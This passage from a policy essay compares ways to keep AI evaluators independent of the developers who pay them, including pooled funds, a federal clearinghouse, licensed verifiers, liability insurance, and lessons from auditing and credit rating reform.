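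Developers would probably ask for some say in the fund's choices, since an evaluator with poor security could leak their secrets. Even a small veto could restore much of the pressure to please the developer. Suppose four evaluators are qualified, the developer may reject one, and the fund picks at random from the other three. If the developer always rejects its harshest critic, an unwelcome report cuts an evaluator's chance of the next job from one in three to zero. On future work worth $6 million, the expected cost is $2 million, slightly more than the $1.8 million in the earlier example, where the developer chose freely. An outside body could instead decide whether an evaluator's security is good enough before anyone knows which developer it will assess.

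A fund also can't protect evaluators from interests that its contributors share. No single company could punish a critic, but all of them might prefer evaluators who don't alarm the public. A fund with five equal contributors would also lose a fifth of its income if one left. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money. Donations from charities would make the fund less dependent on the companies, but some donors may own shares in those companies, a tie that Bak-Coleman criticizes in today's evaluators. The fund would be safer if companies committed their money several years ahead and had no seats on the committee that picks evaluators.

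### A federal clearinghouse

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for a federal clearinghouse under government oversight. The clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees, some of which would help new auditing firms enter the market.

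Like the Gujarat reform, the plan separates the evaluator from the company in selection and pay. Its four main recommendations don't include repeat tests or bonuses for accuracy, although direct government oversight of the auditors could lead to such measures. Accreditation is a weaker safeguard, because it shows an evaluator is competent but not that it did a particular job honestly.

Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so private auditors should do the technical work under federal supervision. But the same influence could reach the clearinghouse. An administration that wanted an industry-friendly result could accredit lenient auditors, and assigning them at random would not protect the public.

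The whole arrangement is voluntary because the fees are. The developers most confident in their models might join, while the others keep choosing their own evaluators. The government could encourage developers to join by requiring a clearinghouse evaluation for federal contracts, or Congress could require them to join.

### Licensed verifiers

Several American bills would use government-licensed private verifiers. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, explains that the government would set safety outcomes, and licensed organisations would compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Developers would opt in to earn a trusted label and more legal certainty. Supporters think private experts can keep up with the technology better than an agency can, and that competition will improve the verifiers' methods.

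Lawmakers have passed or proposed several versions. Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have let certified developers gain protection from some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

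*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the research institute LawAI, points out that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, so verifiers could compete by being easy to satisfy. Protection from lawsuits would make this worse, because developers would gain more from finding a lenient verifier.

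Gujarat's old system supports the objection. Its auditors were certified, could serve a client only for a limited time and risked losing their licences, yet they still reported false readings. A licence deters cheating only if someone is likely to catch it. The comparison is imperfect because Gujarat's auditors were mostly unknown to the public and competed on price, whereas a handful of famous AI verifiers would have reputations to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may do better work in concentrated markets but, citing recent American history, suggest that concentration isn't enough without oversight. Legislators could keep the licences and let the licensing authority assign the verifiers.

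### Insurers in place of auditors

The AI Frontiers essay instead recommends requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it wants an honest assessment.

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $10 billion if a developer's model causes a disaster. If the chance of a full payout is 1% a year, the insurer must collect $100 million a year to break even. If it charges that amount because an evaluator reported 1%, but the true chance is 3%, it loses an expected $200 million a year. It would willingly pay several million dollars for an evaluator who finds the mistake, and has no reason to drop that evaluator for reporting a higher risk.

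LawAI has also published a post by an employee of an AI underwriting company who argues that insurers can encourage precautions that individual customers neglect. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, whereas an insurer that covers most of the street benefits from every fire it prevents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm instead of making customers careless. One relevant condition is that the customer could not pay for all the damage it might cause, which is plausible for a developer facing a catastrophe.

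But the insurer doesn't pay for losses above the limit of its cover. In the example, it would pay $10 billion for either a $10 billion disaster or a $1 trillion one, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst outcomes. Its mistakes, like an evaluator's, could also go unnoticed because disasters are rare, so an insurer that charged too little could win customers and look profitable for years. Developers would normally choose their insurer, so they might favour one that asks few questions.

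Insurers may not be able to price these risks. In another post, LawAI argues that they are unlikely to model many of the most serious AI risks accurately or to persuade developers to reduce them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers ordinary business use, where the risks should be easier to price. Even there, insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never found a good way to verify customers' security.

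Insurance would therefore increase the need for independent evaluators. It would help most with moderate and fairly frequent harms, such as data breaches, which produce claims that insurers can learn from.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a variant in which developers would insure one another. Their mutual insurer would hold the developers' own money, enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. If five developers shared losses equally, a $10 billion claim against one would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would want strict evaluations of the other four. But each would be less keen on being strictly evaluated itself, and they might agree on lenient evaluations for everyone.

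### Auditors after Enron and credit rating agencies

Auditing is one of two older industries that have tried to reduce similar conflicts while still letting clients pay. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former SEC chairmen supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

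Limits on side business would be one of the easiest reforms to copy, and the AI Evaluator Forum already asks for them in its letter. Desai (2026) gives another reason for such limits in *Schellman CEO*. A firm that helped design a developer's safety controls would be checking its own work if it later evaluated them. Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, also notes that September's White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or saying how to handle conflicts. An oversight board could settle such questions. NTIA's *financial assurance*, a US agency's review of public comments on AI accountability, lists a similar board among commenters' suggestions.

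Under these reforms, the client keeps its main source of influence, since a company still pays its auditor and can usually replace it. But one reason they suit accounting better than AI is that public companies must have an audit. An auditor that refuses to give in to a client knows the client will at least have to find another auditor, whereas an AI developer that loses its evaluator can often go without an evaluation.

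Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the borrowers. The ratings differed more when the agency that borrowers paid seemed to have more business at stake. Research on complex mortgage-era securities found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged the securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Both results fit the idea that hope for future business affects an expert's opinion even without a success fee.

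In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge clients upfront for certain ratings, so an agency could earn something even if the client rejected its view. This resembles paying a bank an opinion fee and has the same weakness, because the client still chooses whom to hire next time. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate some securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study of the idea instead, and regulators never adopted it. Reformers in AI can expect similar resistance, since neutral assignment takes power from the companies with the most influence over the rules.

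### The costs of taking the choice away

A neutral body needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that customers who want an AI evaluation now tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators, and outsiders have no accreditation to help them judge the rest. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" in such a young field. Uncertainty about who would be liable if an approved system caused harm also discourages new firms from entering.

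Random assignment does less to limit a developer's influence over evaluators when the list of evaluators is short. Suppose only three organisations can properly test for biological risks and each developer needs a test every six months. Each evaluator would return to the same developer every 18 months on average. The developer could no longer withhold the next assignment, but the two sides would still know each other well, and the developer could still offer jobs to the evaluator's staff.

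Strict limits on ties to the developer, such as bans on other business or recent employment, would leave even fewer eligible evaluators. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An independent evaluator with outdated methods could miss more problems than an expert with a conflict of interest would.

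An assigned evaluator may need months to understand a developer's tools and records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is costly, as in financial auditing. A two-year term would suit AI well, because the evaluator could learn about the developer without worrying about whether it will be invited again. But the evaluator would also have more time to become friendly with the developer's staff, so the two-year limit should be firm.

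Losing voluntary access is probably the most serious short-term drawback. METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic invited it, and a developer might show much less to an evaluator it had not chosen. It could follow the rules and still provide incomplete records, slow computers and staff who are always busy. A law guaranteeing access would largely solve this, but until one exists, a neutral body might get independent opinions based on worse evidence.

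### Remedies that could work alongside disclosure

Disclosure would still be useful under every remedy, because each changes some of an evaluator's ties and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Can it start without a new law? | What would still need disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on side business | Yes, by contract | Smaller dealings, job talks, future access |
| Pooled fund | Yes, if developers agree to pay | The contributors, any evaluator a developer rejected, limits on access |
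| Clearinghouse | Perhaps a voluntary pilot, but not the federal body | The accreditation and assignment rules, limits on access, job talks |
| Licensed verifiers | No | How the developer chose the verifier, fees, past refusals to certify |
| Compulsory insurance | No | The limit of the cover, excluded risks, who hired the evaluator |

Limits on side business are the easiest to combine with the draft disclosure rule. The statement would already list the evaluator's dealings with the developer, so the evaluator and developer could agree on a maximum and readers could check whether they kept to it. A pooled fund could come next, because developers could start one without waiting for Congress. The fund should begin with threshold findings, where evaluators can repeat each other's tests.

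The fund could supplement the evaluations that developers commission, rather than replace them, by paying a second evaluator, chosen at random, to repeat some of the tests in a random sample of them. Developers would keep the experts they trust and would have less reason to cut back those experts' access. Like the auditors in Gujarat, the experts would know that someone else might soon check their results. The AI Evaluator Forum has asked companies to let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ, and the repeated tests would give evaluators results to compare.

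After a few years, the disclosure statements would also show whether findings depend on how the evaluator was chosen. If evaluators chosen by developers regularly reported lower risks than randomly chosen ones with similar access to the same models, there would be a strong case for taking the choice away from developers altogether. If the two groups agreed, disclosure and occasional checks might be enough for that kind of test.
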